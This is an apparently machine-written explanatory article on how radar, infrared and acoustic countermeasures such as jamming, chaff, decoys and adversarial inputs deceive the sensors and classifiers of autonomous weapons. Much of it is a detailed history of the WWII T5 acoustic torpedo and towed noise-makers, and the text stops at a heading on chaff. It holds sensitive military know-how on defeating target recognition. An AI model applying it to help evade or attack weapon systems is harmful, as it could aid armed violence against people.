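# Countermeasures to radar, infrared and acoustic sensors, and their effect on machine perception in autonomous weapons

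## How weapons sense and recognise targets, and how countermeasures interfere

Ships, aircraft, vehicles and soldiers use sensor countermeasures to keep an enemy's sensors from detecting, locating or correctly identifying them. These countermeasures grew out of radio jamming. In July 1904, during the Russo-Japanese War, Russian wireless stations at Port Arthur transmitted noise while Japanese battleships tried to use radio to coordinate an attack on the naval base. In July 1943 British bombers over Hamburg dropped bundles of metal strips, now known as chaff, and the echoes from the strips swamped the German radars. In both cases human operators were receiving the signals and could at least notice that something was wrong.

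An autonomous weapon has no human operator to choose its targets. It relies on a radar, an infrared sensor or a microphone, and on software that turns the measurements into a decision about what to strike. Anyone who can alter the measurements can therefore alter the decision. An object's signature is how it appears to a given sensor (its radar echo, heat radiation or sound), and most countermeasures change a signature, drown it out or copy it.

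### Which weapons count as autonomous

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense has used nearly this definition in its policy since 2012. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives the same basic definition and explains how such weapons work. Sensors measure heat, light, movement, shape, weight, sound or radio signals, and the weapon strikes when those measurements match a generalised "target profile". The user does not know beforehand exactly what the weapon will hit, or when, or where.

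That mechanism does not require artificial intelligence. Richard Moyes uses the landmine as an example in Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020). The target profile of a typical anti-personnel mine is anything that presses on it with more than about 10 kg. For an anti-vehicle mine, the threshold is about 150 kg. The designer had people or vehicles in mind, but the spring inside the mine responds to weight, so a cow can also set it off.

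By this definition, autonomous weapons have existed for decades. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships against missiles, entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. According to Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the gun searches for and detects targets, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and assesses the result with no operator input during the engagement. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) gives as further examples the Aegis naval combat system, the Patriot air-defence system and Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area in search of radars. Yet the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes lethal autonomous weapons as "not yet in widespread development". Much of this disagreement is about what counts as autonomous. US policy has a separate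 category for weapons whose operator watches and can halt an attack, and it excludes mines, whereas the ICRC counts both as autonomous weapons.

There is no agreed international definition of an autonomous weapon. The UN expert group's *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025) describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention, and specifies that a system still qualifies if a person set the parameters of the target. The group has disputed even the verbs, dropping "identify" in May 2025 and restoring it that December. In November 2026 states agreed to work out new rules within two years but, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), left open whether the rules will be binding.

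Most homing missiles are not classed as autonomous weapons. If a pilot picks out an aircraft and fires a "fire and forget" missile at it, US policy classes the missile as semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. The ICRC likewise excludes weapons that only lock on to a target defined in advance. These distinctions concern the choice of target before launch, but countermeasures usually act afterwards. When the aircraft releases a flare, the missile's seeker (the sensor and processing that steer it) detects two hot objects, and its circuits must determine which one the missile follows. Many older homing weapons have always selected among signals in this way, with no person to correct a bad selection. Regardless of their legal classification, they therefore belong with autonomous weapons in the study of countermeasures.

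### From sensing to attack

Moyes reduces every autonomous weapon to a sequence in which a sensor produces data, a machine analyses the data, and the weapon applies force at a particular time and place if the analysis meets certain conditions. Most problems arise in the analysis, which usually involves detection, classification and tracking.

A radar sends out a pulse of radio energy and records the echoes. The delay of an echo gives the target's distance, the direction of the antenna gives its bearing, and the power of the echo gives a rough idea of its size. A countermeasure can interfere at this stage by weakening the echo, burying it in noise or adding false echoes.

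Most of what a radar receives is noise from its own electronics and echoes from ground, sea and rain. Detection separates possible targets from this background. In the simplest form, the software keeps any return stronger than a set threshold. A low threshold produces more false alarms (reports of a target where there is none), while a high one misses faint targets. Many radars therefore adjust the threshold continuously. They estimate the background power around each point and keep only returns that exceed it by some margin, which holds the false alarm rate roughly constant. This works well against rain, but a jammer can exploit it by adding noise, which raises the background estimate and the threshold with it, so real targets can fall below it.

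A radar's range depends on the chance of detection required. Published figures for the YLC-4, a Chinese surveillance radar, assume a target with an echoing area of two square metres and a false alarm probability of one in a million. Its range is 410 km for a 50% chance of detection and 380 km for an 80% chance.

Software then classifies each detection, assigning it to a category such as "aircraft", "truck" or "not a target". In military use, engineers call this automatic target recognition. This step applies the target profile, which a decoy has to match. Moyes lists existing weapons whose profiles use heat and shape (certain anti-armour munitions), acoustic signature (certain torpedoes) and radar signature (certain systems that shoot down missiles). He also points out that a very narrow profile misses real targets whose signature is slightly off, while a crude one includes things that nobody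 meant to attack. A designer who narrows the profile to exclude decoys therefore makes it easier to conceal real targets.

Tracking links detections over time. A rotating radar produces new detections every few seconds, and the tracking software matches them to objects and discards those that fit no plausible path. A false echo that starts on top of the real one and gradually drifts away can pull the track with it, because the software never detects an implausible jump. Some systems track objects before classifying them, because the way an object moves helps identify it. For example, a bundle of chaff can be distinguished from an aircraft because it slows almost to a stop shortly after release.

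An error from an earlier stage carries through to the attack unless a later stage or a person catches it. According to the ICRC, human operators supervise almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. That safeguard is weaker when the engagement lasts seconds or when the operator's display shows the same corrupted data.

### What each sensor measures

The radar equation gives the greatest distance R at which a radar can detect a target:

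R = [ P G² λ² σ / ((4π)³ P_min) ]^(1/4)

Here P is the transmitted power, G describes how tightly the antenna focuses it, λ is the wavelength and P_min is the weakest echo the receiver can detect. Only σ, the radar cross section, depends on the target. Knott's *Radar Cross Section* defines it as the projected area of a metal sphere that would return the same echo.

The fourth root arises because the signal spreads out twice. The power reaching each square metre falls with the square of the distance on the way to the target, and does so again as the echo returns. Cutting a target's cross section sixteenfold therefore halves the range at which a radar detects it. For the YLC-4, a cut from 2 square metres to an eighth of a square metre would reduce the range from 410 km to 205 km. Halving the cross section shortens the range by only 16%, which is why modest reductions help so little and why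 designers of stealth aircraft go to such lengths to achieve large ones. Skolnik notes in the *Radar Handbook* that range also grows only with the fourth root of transmitter power, so doubling the range takes sixteen times the power.

Knott notes that nearly every real target, unlike a sphere, returns a radar echo that varies significantly with the viewing angle. A classifier therefore has to recognise the same truck from many different radar signatures. A decoy needs to resemble the truck only from the directions in which the weapon is likely to approach.

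An infrared sensor measures heat radiation. For a surface at absolute temperature T (in kelvins), the Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power that each square metre radiates:

M = ε × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × T⁴ watts per square metre

The emissivity ε, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect emitter. A perfect emitter at 330 kelvins (57 °C) is 10% hotter on the absolute scale than one at 300 kelvins (27 °C), but it radiates 46% more, about 672 watts per square metre against 459. Even small temperature differences therefore stand out well, and a hot engine is more conspicuous still.

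Lowering a surface's emissivity proportionally reduces the radiation it emits but makes it more reflective, so the sensor receives more reflected radiation from the sky, the ground and the sun. Detection ultimately depends on the target's contrast with its background. The infrared signature of a truck in a field changes with the time of day, the weather and the load on its engine. The formula also sums over all wavelengths, whereas a real sensor responds to a limited band, so it describes general behaviour rather than what a particular seeker would measure. Infrared sensors are hard to notice because they emit nothing, and they have finer angular resolution than radar, but the atmosphere and bad weather reduce their range.

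For sound from a small source in open space, the level L₂ at distance r₂ follows from the level L₁ at distance r₁:

L₂ = L₁ − 20 log₁₀(r₂ / r₁)

Sound loses 6 decibels (dB) with each doubling of distance, which leaves a quarter of the intensity. An engine that measures 80 dB at 10 metres measures 74 dB at 20 metres and, if nothing else interferes, 40 dB at one kilometre. The surroundings nearly always change these figures. Wind and terrain bend and block sound in air, and in shallow water the surface and the seabed confine it, so that it loses less than 6 dB per doubling.

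An acoustic, radar or infrared sensor that measures only signal strength cannot distinguish a small source nearby from a large one further away. For example, a noisemaker at half the distance of a ship can be 6 dB quieter than the ship and still sound equally loud at the sensor.

### Concealment, jamming and decoys

Concealment reduces an object's signature or makes it resemble the background. Shaping and absorbent coatings do this for radar, insulation and cooling do it for infrared, and quieter machinery does it for sound. If concealment works, the object's signal does not cross the detection threshold, so later processing stages never receive it.

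Jamming means sending or reflecting energy into a sensor so that real targets disappear in noise or false signals. At long range, a modest transmitter can hide the radar echo of a large aircraft, because the jamming travels only one way and weakens with the square of the distance, while the echo weakens with the fourth power. Each time the distance halves, the jamming becomes four times stronger and the echo sixteen times stronger, until the radar can detect the echo through the jamming, which is called "burn-through". Jamming also reveals the jammer's direction, and some missiles switch to homing on it when it becomes too strong for their normal radar mode.

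A decoy is an object or signal made to pass for a real target, and it can be simple. During the Vietnam War, communist soldiers placed bags of urine beside the American "people sniffers" along jungle trails and played recordings of vehicles next to the microphones, and American aircraft bombed the empty jungle. The sensors had worked as designed, detecting the smell of people and the sound of trucks.

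These types overlap. A large cloud of chaff can hide everything behind it, while a compact one can be mistaken for a ship. The types are easier to distinguish by their effects on the chain. Concealment causes missed targets, decoys cause false ones, and jamming can cause either, depending on whether it hides echoes or imitates them.

Engineers respond with counter-countermeasures, which are changes to a sensor or its processing that reduce the effect of a countermeasure. A radar can hop between frequencies, which forces the jammer to spread its power over all of them. It can also vary the frequency within each pulse in a set pattern and boost only the returns that carry that pattern. Designers can combine different kinds of sensors (sensor fusion), so that a decoy has to imitate heat as well as a radar echo. Each of these methods can still be countered, for example by a jammer that records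 the radar's pulse and sends it back with the pattern intact.

### Fixed rules and trained classifiers

How a weapon responds to countermeasures depends heavily on how its software recognises a target. The older method is a fixed rule written by engineers. The crudest rule is to follow the strongest echo, the hottest point or the loudest sound. The Harpy munition uses a more elaborate rule. According to the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), it searches for radar emissions, compares each with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, dives on a confirmed match and breaks off if the radar stops transmitting.

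When a weapon recognises targets by a fixed rule, the countermeasure follows almost directly from that rule. A defender can counter "follow the strongest echo" by supplying a stronger echo. A radar crew can counter Harpy's rule by switching off the transmitter, but then has no radar coverage for as long as the munition stays overhead. CEPA's *Between Killer Robots and Flawless AI* observes that systems built for specific target sets, in uncluttered surroundings, behave in a largely predictable way. This predictability reassures their users, but it also helps an enemy who has captured such a system or watched enough of them in action to guess the rule.

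To build a trained classifier, engineers instead collect many labelled examples, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Nobody writes the recognition test, and it can't simply be read from the trained model. SPICE-250, a guided bomb from the Israeli company Rafael, has a mode of this type, in which software learns the characteristics of target types before the strike and matches images from the bomb's seeker against them. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) credits neural networks, along with better processors and cameras, with making a wider variety of target profiles possible.

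Such a classifier can reject decoys that would defeat a cruder seeker, such as a flare, which is hotter than an aircraft but does not have an aircraft's shape. Its weakness is that it relies on whatever features happened to separate the classes in its training data, and these may have little to do with what makes something a military target. If most of the tanks in the training images stood on bare earth, the classifier may treat bare earth as evidence of a tank.

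This leads to two kinds of failure that people often confuse. One is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Snow, a new paint scheme or a dirty lens can cause it without any enemy action. Systems that use fixed rules have the same problem. In 1983 Soviet early-warning satellites picked up sunlight glinting on clouds, and the computer processing their data reported American missile launches. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the alarm false. An enemy can also cause a shift on purpose, for instance by draping a net over a vehicle, without knowing anything about the model.

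An adversarial example is an input altered by calculation so that a trained model gets it wrong. Write f for the classifier, x for the original input and y for its correct label. The attacker looks for a change δ, no larger than some limit b, that makes the model's error as large as possible:

maximise Loss( f(x + δ), y ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ b

The limit keeps the change small or inconspicuous. In one experiment, researchers altered an image of a turtle so that a classifier labelled it a rifle. In another, a few stickers on a stop sign made a classifier label it a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. People still recognised the turtle and the stop sign.

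How the attacker finds δ depends on what they know about the system. The standard terms come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose most recent taxonomy is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits* describes a white-box attacker as having full knowledge of the system and a black-box attacker as having only limited access. A white-box attacker can compute how each pixel affects the score and change every pixel in the most damaging direction. A black-box attacker can submit many inputs and study the outputs, or train a substitute model, attack that, and hope the same attack works on the original. Researchers usually report success as a fooling rate, the share of test inputs for which the attack makes the model give a wrong answer.

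A high fooling rate in the white-box setting is limited evidence that an attack would work against a weapon. An enemy seldom has the model, can hardly send thousands of test images to a missile, and cannot edit pixels inside a seeker. The change has to be made to a physical object and still work at different distances and angles and in different weather. A net or a heated dummy must also work under these conditions, but it does not depend on a calculation that may fail against the next software version.

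Training on more varied data, including examples with snow and nets, is a reasonable remedy for distribution shift. It helps less against a calculated attack, because the attacker can repeat the calculation on the retrained model.

### What decoys do to the odds

A small calculation shows why decoys can work even against a good detector (a model that finds and labels objects in an image or signal). Suppose an area holds 1,000 objects, of which 10 are targets. The detector finds 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of the other objects.

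It then raises 9.5 correct alarms on average, and 9.9 false ones because it mistakes 1% of the 990 other objects for targets. Only 49% of the alarms are right, because targets are so rare that even a 1% error rate on the other objects produces about as many alarms as the targets do.

Now the defender adds 50 decoys, and the detector accepts 80% of them. That makes 40 more false alarms. The 9.5 correct alarms now sit among 59.4 in all, and about 16% are right. In general, with T targets, N ordinary objects and D decoys, and with d, f and a for the shares of each that the detector flags:

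share of alarms that are right = dT / (dT + fN + aD)

The table varies the assumptions. All of the numbers are illustrative.

| Situation | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure | 9.5 | 9.9 | 49% |
| Concealment halves the detection rate, no decoys | 4.8 | 9.9 | 32% |
| 50 decoys, 80% accepted | 9.5 | 49.9 | 16% |
| Same decoys, but no ordinary object ever flagged | 9.5 | 40.0 | 19% |
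| Same decoys, only 10% accepted | 9.5 | 14.9 | 39% |
| Stricter detector: flags 70% of targets, 0.5% of ordinary objects, 20% of decoys | 7.0 | 15.0 | 32% |

When decoys are present, perfecting the detector on ordinary objects raises the share only from 16% to 19%. Training it to reject decoys helps much more, but part of that improvement comes from a stricter detector that misses a quarter of the targets it used to find. This illustrates the tension Moyes describes between narrow and crude profiles.

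Decoys make the attacker waste ammunition. Without them, an attacker who has 20 weapons and sends one at each alarm can cover practically every alarm and reach nine or ten targets. When decoys raise the number of alarms to 59, the same 20 weapons, spread at random over them, reach about three targets. A test without decoys would not reveal this difference, because the detector still finds 95% of the targets and still flags 1% of the ordinary objects. The difference comes from the 80% of decoys that the detector flags, and to learn that rate the weapon's owner has to test against decoys like the ones the enemy will use.

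## Acoustic homing torpedoes and noise-making decoys

In September 1943 German U-boats began firing the T5, a torpedo that steered towards the noise of a ship's propellers. The British called it the Gnat. Its seeker always turned towards the louder side and had no classifier. The Allies responded by towing decoys louder than the ships they protected. *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, a US Navy analysis from 1946, covers the contest from the first intelligence reports to trials with captured torpedoes.

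### How the T5 steered

A U-boat fired the T5 like an ordinary torpedo, on a straight course calculated to meet the ship. Two hydrophones (underwater microphones) in the torpedo's nose pointed 30 degrees to the left and right of straight ahead. They did not control the rudder for the first 500 metres, which reduced the risk that the torpedo would home on the U-boat. After that, a circuit switched between them 108 times a second and compared their signals. When one side was louder by about 2 dB, the rudder swung hard over to that side and stayed there until the other side was louder by the same margin, so the torpedo weaved towards its target. Because the circuit used the ratio of the two signals, it worked with both faint and loud sources.

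The hydrophones were most sensitive to frequencies well above the range of human hearing. American engineers measured a peak at 27.5 kHz on captured torpedoes. NavWeaps gives a design figure of about 24.5 kHz, chosen to match the propeller noise of an escort moving at 10 to 18 knots. Much of this noise comes from bubbles that form and collapse around the blades.

The T5 ran at 24.5 knots and had a minimum turning radius of about 73 metres, so a torpedo fired from ahead of a ship usually missed the propellers on its first pass. For such shots the crew chose a setting that kept the rudder over after the signal faded, so the torpedo circled until it picked up the ship again. American calculations showed that it would hit an unprotected ship by the third pass at the latest. For shots from behind, a second setting returned the torpedo to its original course when it lost the signal, because circling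 would have left it too far behind a retreating ship.

The T5's main targets were the warships that escorted convoys. An escort was hard to hit with an ordinary torpedo because it was small, fast and often heading straight for the U-boat, which left only its narrow bow to aim at. Against the T5, speed became a disadvantage because it made the ship louder.

### Towed noise-makers

The simplest way for a ship to hide from the T5 torpedo was to slow down. Slowing from 15 knots to 7 made a ship so much quieter that the torpedo's homing range fell to about a fifth, but it also made the ship an easier target for other torpedoes. A ship could also outrun the T5 at 20 knots or more, but many ships were not that fast.

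The Allies already had a suitable decoy in their minesweeping equipment. It consisted of two parallel steel bars towed behind a ship. The flow of water knocked the bars together, making more noise than a ship at all frequencies above 1 kHz. The British version, Foxer, had two noise-makers side by side, each about 20 dB louder than a ship. The American FXR used one, and the Canadians built their own version, CAT.

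The effect of a louder decoy follows from the way sound spreads. If the decoy is E decibels louder than the ship, the two are equally loud at the torpedo where

distance to decoy / distance to ship = 10^(E/20)

For a 12 dB advantage, the ratio is about 4. With the decoy 174 metres behind the propellers, as on early FXR sets, the ship's noise is stronger only within roughly 35 to 60 metres of the propellers, depending on direction. Anywhere else, a seeker equally sensitive in all directions would steer for the decoy.

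The T5 was not equally sensitive in all directions, which led to the main difference between the British and American designs. A noise-maker was too small to set off the torpedo, which could run over it and continue towards the ship. If the hydrophones received almost nothing from behind, the torpedo would then lose the decoy's sound while the ship was still ahead. The British therefore towed two noise-makers about 90 metres apart, so that a torpedo that had passed one would still have the other to its side. The first American studies assumed that the torpedo received sound equally well from all directions, in which case one noise-maker was enough.

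Neither the British nor the American navy had a T5 to examine. The *South-West Pacific Anti-Submarine Report* (Navy Office, Melbourne, 1944) explains that three months before the first attacks, the British designed Foxer to defeat most of the plausible combinations of hydrophone pattern and rudder control. The Americans collected prisoners' accounts, some of them wrong, and used one to reconstruct the nose of an earlier German torpedo. The reconstructed nose was 28 dB less sensitive to the rear than in its most sensitive direction, which seemed to confirm that a single noise-maker would be enough.

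On 4 June 1944 the escort carrier *Guadalcanal* and its escorts captured the submarine U-505 with two T5s on board. In these the sensitivity to the rear was 42 dB below the maximum. By then the Americans had a louder noise-maker, FXR Mk 4, with an advantage of about 30 dB at the torpedo's frequency, but even this could fail. Consider a torpedo that has run 60 metres past the decoy, with the ship's propellers 114 metres ahead. The decoy gains 30 dB from its loudness and almost 6 dB from being closer, but loses 42 dB because it is directly behind, so the ship is about 6 dB stronger. (This is a rough figure, since it takes the ship's noise at the seeker's full sensitivity.)

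In October 1944 the Americans observed 20 runs with the captured torpedoes, and the noise-makers gave good protection. The torpedoes never passed directly over the decoy, because they weaved far more widely than predicted. Engineers found the reason only after the war. The clatter of the decoy's pipes had sharper peaks than propeller noise, and at close range the torpedo's amplifier handled these peaks badly. A difference of 2 to 3 dB between the hydrophones was enough to move the rudder for ship noise, but the pipes required more than 12 dB, a difference that never occurred in any direction. The torpedo therefore kept turning until the decoy was far enough to one side for its signal to weaken, so the decoy worked partly because its noise differed from a ship's.

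That protection depended on a quirk in one amplifier. Some T5s had a different amplifier, and the Americans never tested one of those torpedoes against a noise-maker. The British approved a single-decoy version of Foxer in December 1944, after the American trials, but towed it twice as far behind the ship in case torpedoes with the other amplifier did not weave.

A decoy could also lead a torpedo into the ship. A T5 fired from almost straight ahead had to pass along the hull to reach the noise-maker behind the ship. In the trials, one fired from 11 degrees off the bow hit the ship, while three fired from about 20 degrees missed by 30 metres or more. Captains had orders to keep any known U-boat more than 20 degrees off the bow.

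American analysts also considered making noise by firing machine guns into the water or setting off strings of small explosive charges, but they advised against sources with fewer than about 20 bursts a second. A designer would want the seeker to average its input over a short time to suppress the torpedo's own irregular noise, and such a seeker would respond more to the steady sound of a ship than to such bursts.

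### What the decoy cost its user

The noise-maker interfered with the sonar an escort used to find submarines, and its sound warned the U-boat that a warship was coming. The towline limited how sharply the ship could turn, and one early American set worked only between 12 and 19 knots. According to Navy Office, Melbourne, the British fitted a complete escort group with Foxer 17 days after the first reported casualty, but crews disliked it, and some ships left it unused for a long time. Bad Atlantic weather and faults in the towing gear contributed to this.

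Towing the decoy only after detecting a U-boat would have greatly reduced its drawbacks, but would often have been too late. In 7 of the 14 hits on escorts up to May 1944, nobody suspected a submarine until it was within about 2,300 metres.

The Americans also considered disposable noise-makers, which would have left the ship free to manoeuvre. But a ship would have had to launch one at least every 90 seconds for as long as an attack was possible. This was practical only with a sensor that could warn of an approaching torpedo, and none existed.

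### How well the torpedo and the decoy worked

U-boats first used the T5 on a large scale against convoys ONS 18 and ON 202 from 20 to 22 September 1943. The convoys lost six merchant ships and three escorts, and a fourth escort, HMS *Lagan*, lost its stern. A German war order claimed 12 escorts sunk. Allied records disagree about how many of the four escorts the T5 hit. *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo* credits it with hitting *Lagan* and at least two of the sunken escorts, whereas Navy Office, Melbourne lists all four as probable victims.

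German crews often judged a T5 hit by sound, because they had orders to dive to 60 metres and go silent after firing in case the torpedo circled back to their own submarine. In a January 1944 command log published by U-boat Archive, U-271 reported hitting a destroyer 11 minutes after firing, with no observation possible. A British estimate in U-boat Archive's *German U-boat Torpedoes and Mines* puts the T5's speed at 24 knots and its range at about 5,500 metres, a run of roughly seven and a half minutes. The explosion may well have come from a spent torpedo, since the same document lists sinking at the end of the run as a possible trigger for the warhead.

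Totals for the whole war differ as well. WW2DB's *G7es Type V Torpedo*, an entry in a hobby database, gives the highest figures.

| Quantity | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| T5s fired | 640 | NavWeaps |
| T5s fired | more than 700 | WW2DB |
| Probable hits | 51 (32 anti-submarine ships, 19 merchant ships) | *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo* |
| Ships sunk | about 29, calculated from its sinking rates | *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo* |
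| Ships lost | 77 | WW2DB |

The American analysts did not have complete German records and often could not tell which type of torpedo had hit a ship, so their count is probably too low. By any of these figures, only about one T5 in ten hit or sank a ship. Not all of the failures were due to decoys, because many of the torpedoes were probably duds.

Seven of the 32 anti-submarine ships were towing noise-makers when they were torpedoed. Two had American sets, three had Canadian ones and two had the British single version in poor condition. None had the twin Foxer. This is consistent with a September 1944 statement by Navy Office, Melbourne, that, with two possible exceptions, no ship had become a casualty while towing a working twin set or following the recommended tactics. But nobody recorded how many torpedoes each kind of decoy drew away, so the figures cannot show that two noise-makers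 were better than one.

The T5 had little success in October 1943, when the noise-makers and new evasive tactics came into use. *Aircraft Defeat U-boats Attempted Come-back and Force Adoption of Maximum Submergence*, a companion chapter to the American analysis, gives other reasons for the poor German results that month. The Allies routed convoys around the U-boats and sank 22 U-boats in the North Atlantic, 17 of them from the air, and German crews attacked less aggressively.

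The noise-makers may also have prevented some attacks. U-boats reportedly had orders not to fire a T5 near a noise-maker unless they were almost directly behind the target.

### How later torpedoes tell a ship from a decoy

German designers produced an improved version, the T11, which NavWeaps describes as less affected by Foxer, but it came too late for the war. At least three were on board U-534 when British aircraft sank it on 5 May 1945.

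A torpedo with active sonar sends out pulses of sound and measures the echoes, so its seeker can compare more than loudness. A small noise-maker returns only a weak echo, however loud it is. The War Zone's *The Shadowy World Of Submarine And Ship-Launched Torpedo Countermeasures* reports that devices that only mask a submarine with noise do not work against most modern torpedoes. These devices cover the submarine's broadband noise but cannot reliably hide it from active sonar or from a search for individual tones.

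An echo can also reveal the target's size. Sound travels at about 1,500 metres per second in water, so when a 100-metre ship is seen end on, the echo from its far end arrives 0.13 seconds after the echo from its near end. Seen from the side at 300 metres, the same ship spans about 19 degrees. A small decoy returns one short echo from a single direction.

Motion changes the frequency of the echo. For a target approaching at speed v, a pulse of frequency f and a speed of sound c, the change is approximately

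Δf = 2vf / c

A ship approaching at 15 knots raises the frequency of a reflected 25 kHz pulse by about 260 Hz, after correction for the torpedo's own speed, while a drifting decoy causes almost no shift.

A T5 that overshot a noise-maker turned back to it, because its circuits stored no record of the previous pass. A later torpedo with a computer can record that it found no hull at the predicted position, exclude that position and resume its search elsewhere.

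Each of these tests can also reject a real ship. A ship that has stopped causes no frequency shift, and one seen from the bow spans only a small angle. Moyes describes the same difficulty with narrow target profiles.

Decoys that imitate echoes are as old as Foxer. During the war, U-boats released canisters that produced a cloud of gas bubbles, which reflected the pulses of Allied sonar and gave the operator a false target. The cloud did not move, so a later German decoy had a motor to carry it away from the submarine.

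An electronic decoy can deceive an active torpedo by receiving its sonar pulse and sending back a copy. It can stretch the copy to imitate a long hull and shift its frequency to imitate movement. The War Zone describes Vist-E, a Russian decoy weighing about 14 kg that emits masking noise, jams active sonar and produces false echoes. The US Navy has looked for a towed projector that transmits ship-like sounds, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy researchers survey industry for underwater acoustic projector for LCS torpedo defense*. A single small decoy sends all its signals from one point, so a torpedo that can measure angles precisely may recognise it at close range.

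### Trained classifiers of ship sound

Engineers also train classifiers to recognise ships by their noise. The published research mostly concerns sonar in general, and navies keep their torpedo software secret. *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (Omeke, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026) describes one military use, in which the US defence research agency DARPA has deployed thousands of floats with onboard vessel classification under its Ocean of Things programme.

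Most classifiers do not use the raw recording. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Evidence*, describe three common ways of processing it first:

- LOFAR analysis picks out steady tones, many of which come from engines and other machinery.
- DEMON analysis measures how propeller noise rises and falls as the blades turn. A four-bladed propeller turning twice a second produces a beat at 2 Hz and another at 8 Hz, which reveal the shaft speed and the number of blades.
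- Mel-frequency features summarise how the energy is distributed across frequency bands.

These features would expose some old decoys. The pipes of the FXR Mk 4 struck each other 90 to 115 times a second, far faster than the beat of a ship's propeller, so DEMON analysis should easily distinguish the decoy from a ship. But a projector that plays recorded ship noise also reproduces the propeller beat.

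Feng, Ma and Zhu (2025), in *Graph Embedding with Mel-spectrograms for Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition*, convert recordings to 16,000 samples a second, which removes everything above 8 kHz. The T5 torpedo's most sensitive band lay far above that limit, so a decoy that transmitted only in that band would have no effect on their classifier.

Training data are scarce, which Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Modulation Feature Enhancement with a Multi-Stage Attention Network for Underwater Acoustic*, attribute to secrecy about the targets and the cost of recording at sea. A research vessel costs $20,000 to $50,000 a day, according to Omeke and colleagues. The existing recordings also include many examples of some types of ship and few of others. A model trained on them tends to favour the common types, so Yu and colleagues give more weight in training to errors on rare ones.

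Zhang and colleagues avoid the shortage by simulating the noise of four types of vessel, with every property of the ship and the water known exactly. Their system reports physical evidence, such as the shaft speed, before it classifies the vessel, and can describe an unfamiliar ship without forcing it into one of the four categories. They report accurate recognition, but only on simulated recordings, which lack any distortion the programmers did not include.

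General-purpose AI models are poor at identifying underwater sounds. Zhang and colleagues cite a benchmark, UA-Bench, that tested nine openly available audio-language models, with no special training, on synthetic underwater sounds. The best model identified the exact category 13.1% of the time, against 7.7% for random guessing. Only four of the nine did reliably better with the sound than with a silent recording.

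Even without a decoy, the sea can make a ship sound like something else. Sound bends as temperature, salinity and pressure change, and in shallow water it reflects off the surface and the seabed. Omeke and colleagues report that reflections can arrive more than 100 milliseconds apart, which is long enough to damage the features a classifier depends on. For example, an 8 Hz propeller beat repeats every 125 milliseconds, so an equally strong reflection arriving 62.5 milliseconds late removes the beat by filling the quiet half of each cycle.

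Background noise adds to the problem. Distant shipping is loudest between 10 and 1,000 Hz, the range of many machinery tones, and snapping shrimp produce intense clicks across a wide range of frequencies. Conditions can also change quickly. When Feng and colleagues divided a 20-second ship recording into half-second pieces, some fitted the statistics of ordinary random noise and others clearly did not. Using a classifier in a different place or season from the one it was trained in may therefore introduce a distribution shift.

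Sounds add together in water, so an enemy can use a loudspeaker to alter an acoustic sensor's input without access to its electronics, which is an advantage over someone attacking an image classifier. To cause errors, an adversarial sound would still have to remain effective despite reflections and delays on its way to the hydrophone, and these differ from place to place and change as the ships move.

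Public collections such as ShipsEar and DeepShip contain recordings of ordinary vessel traffic, so accuracy on them does not measure resistance to decoys. Having the classifier output its evidence, as Zhang and colleagues do, would help an operator catch a crude noise-maker with no plausible shaft speed. It would help much less against a recording of a real ship, because the shaft speed and number of blades would be correct.

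## Radar-guided anti-ship missiles, chaff and false targets

Most anti-ship missiles carry their own radar. The T5 torpedo could only compare how loud the sound was on its two sides, but a radar seeker also measures distance, so it can ignore echoes from outside a small region around its target. Within that region, early seekers had much the same weakness as the torpedo, because they steered towards the centre of all the energy they received. Ships under attack have exploited this since 1973 by firing clouds of chaff.

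### How a radar seeker follows a ship

A missile fired from long range first flies on inertial guidance, using its own measurements of acceleration to reach the target's expected position. Its seeker switches on only near the end of the flight. Brooks (2022), in *Was the "Atlantic conveyor" sacrificed to save the British from defeat?*, says the seeker of the French Exocet of 1982 switched on about 5 miles from the target. The missile covered about 10 miles a minute, so the seeker had around 30 seconds to search, lock on to an echo and steer the missile towards its source.

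After locking on, the seeker tracks the echo in range and in angle. Katsicogiannis (1985), in *Optimal Estimation of Target in Clutter (Chaff) from Radar*, describes the usual method for range. The seeker opens two short time windows, called gates, one just before the moment when it expects the echo and one just after. If E is the amount of signal in the early gate and L the amount in the late gate, the tracking error is proportional to

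(L − E) / (L + E)

This ratio is zero when the echo is centred between the gates and positive when the target is further away than expected. The seeker shifts the gates accordingly and repeats the measurement. Dividing by the total keeps the correction the same for strong and weak echoes.

To measure a target's angle, some seekers swing the radar beam in a small circle around the antenna's axis. A target on the axis returns a steady echo, while the echo from a target to one side rises and falls once per circle. The seeker uses the size of this variation to determine how far to turn the antenna, and its timing to determine which way. Newer "monopulse" seekers find the angle error from a single pulse by comparing several beams, so a jammer gains little by varying the strength of its signal.

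A radar's pulse length and beam width set the size of its resolution cell, the region within which it cannot separate two objects. A pulse lasting t seconds merges objects less than ct/2 apart in range, where c is the speed of light. At distance R, a beam θ radians wide merges objects less than Rθ apart across the beam. With a pulse of one microsecond and a beam of 5 degrees (illustrative values), the cell is 150 metres deep and, at 5 km, about 440 metres wide.

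### Why chaff moves the aim point

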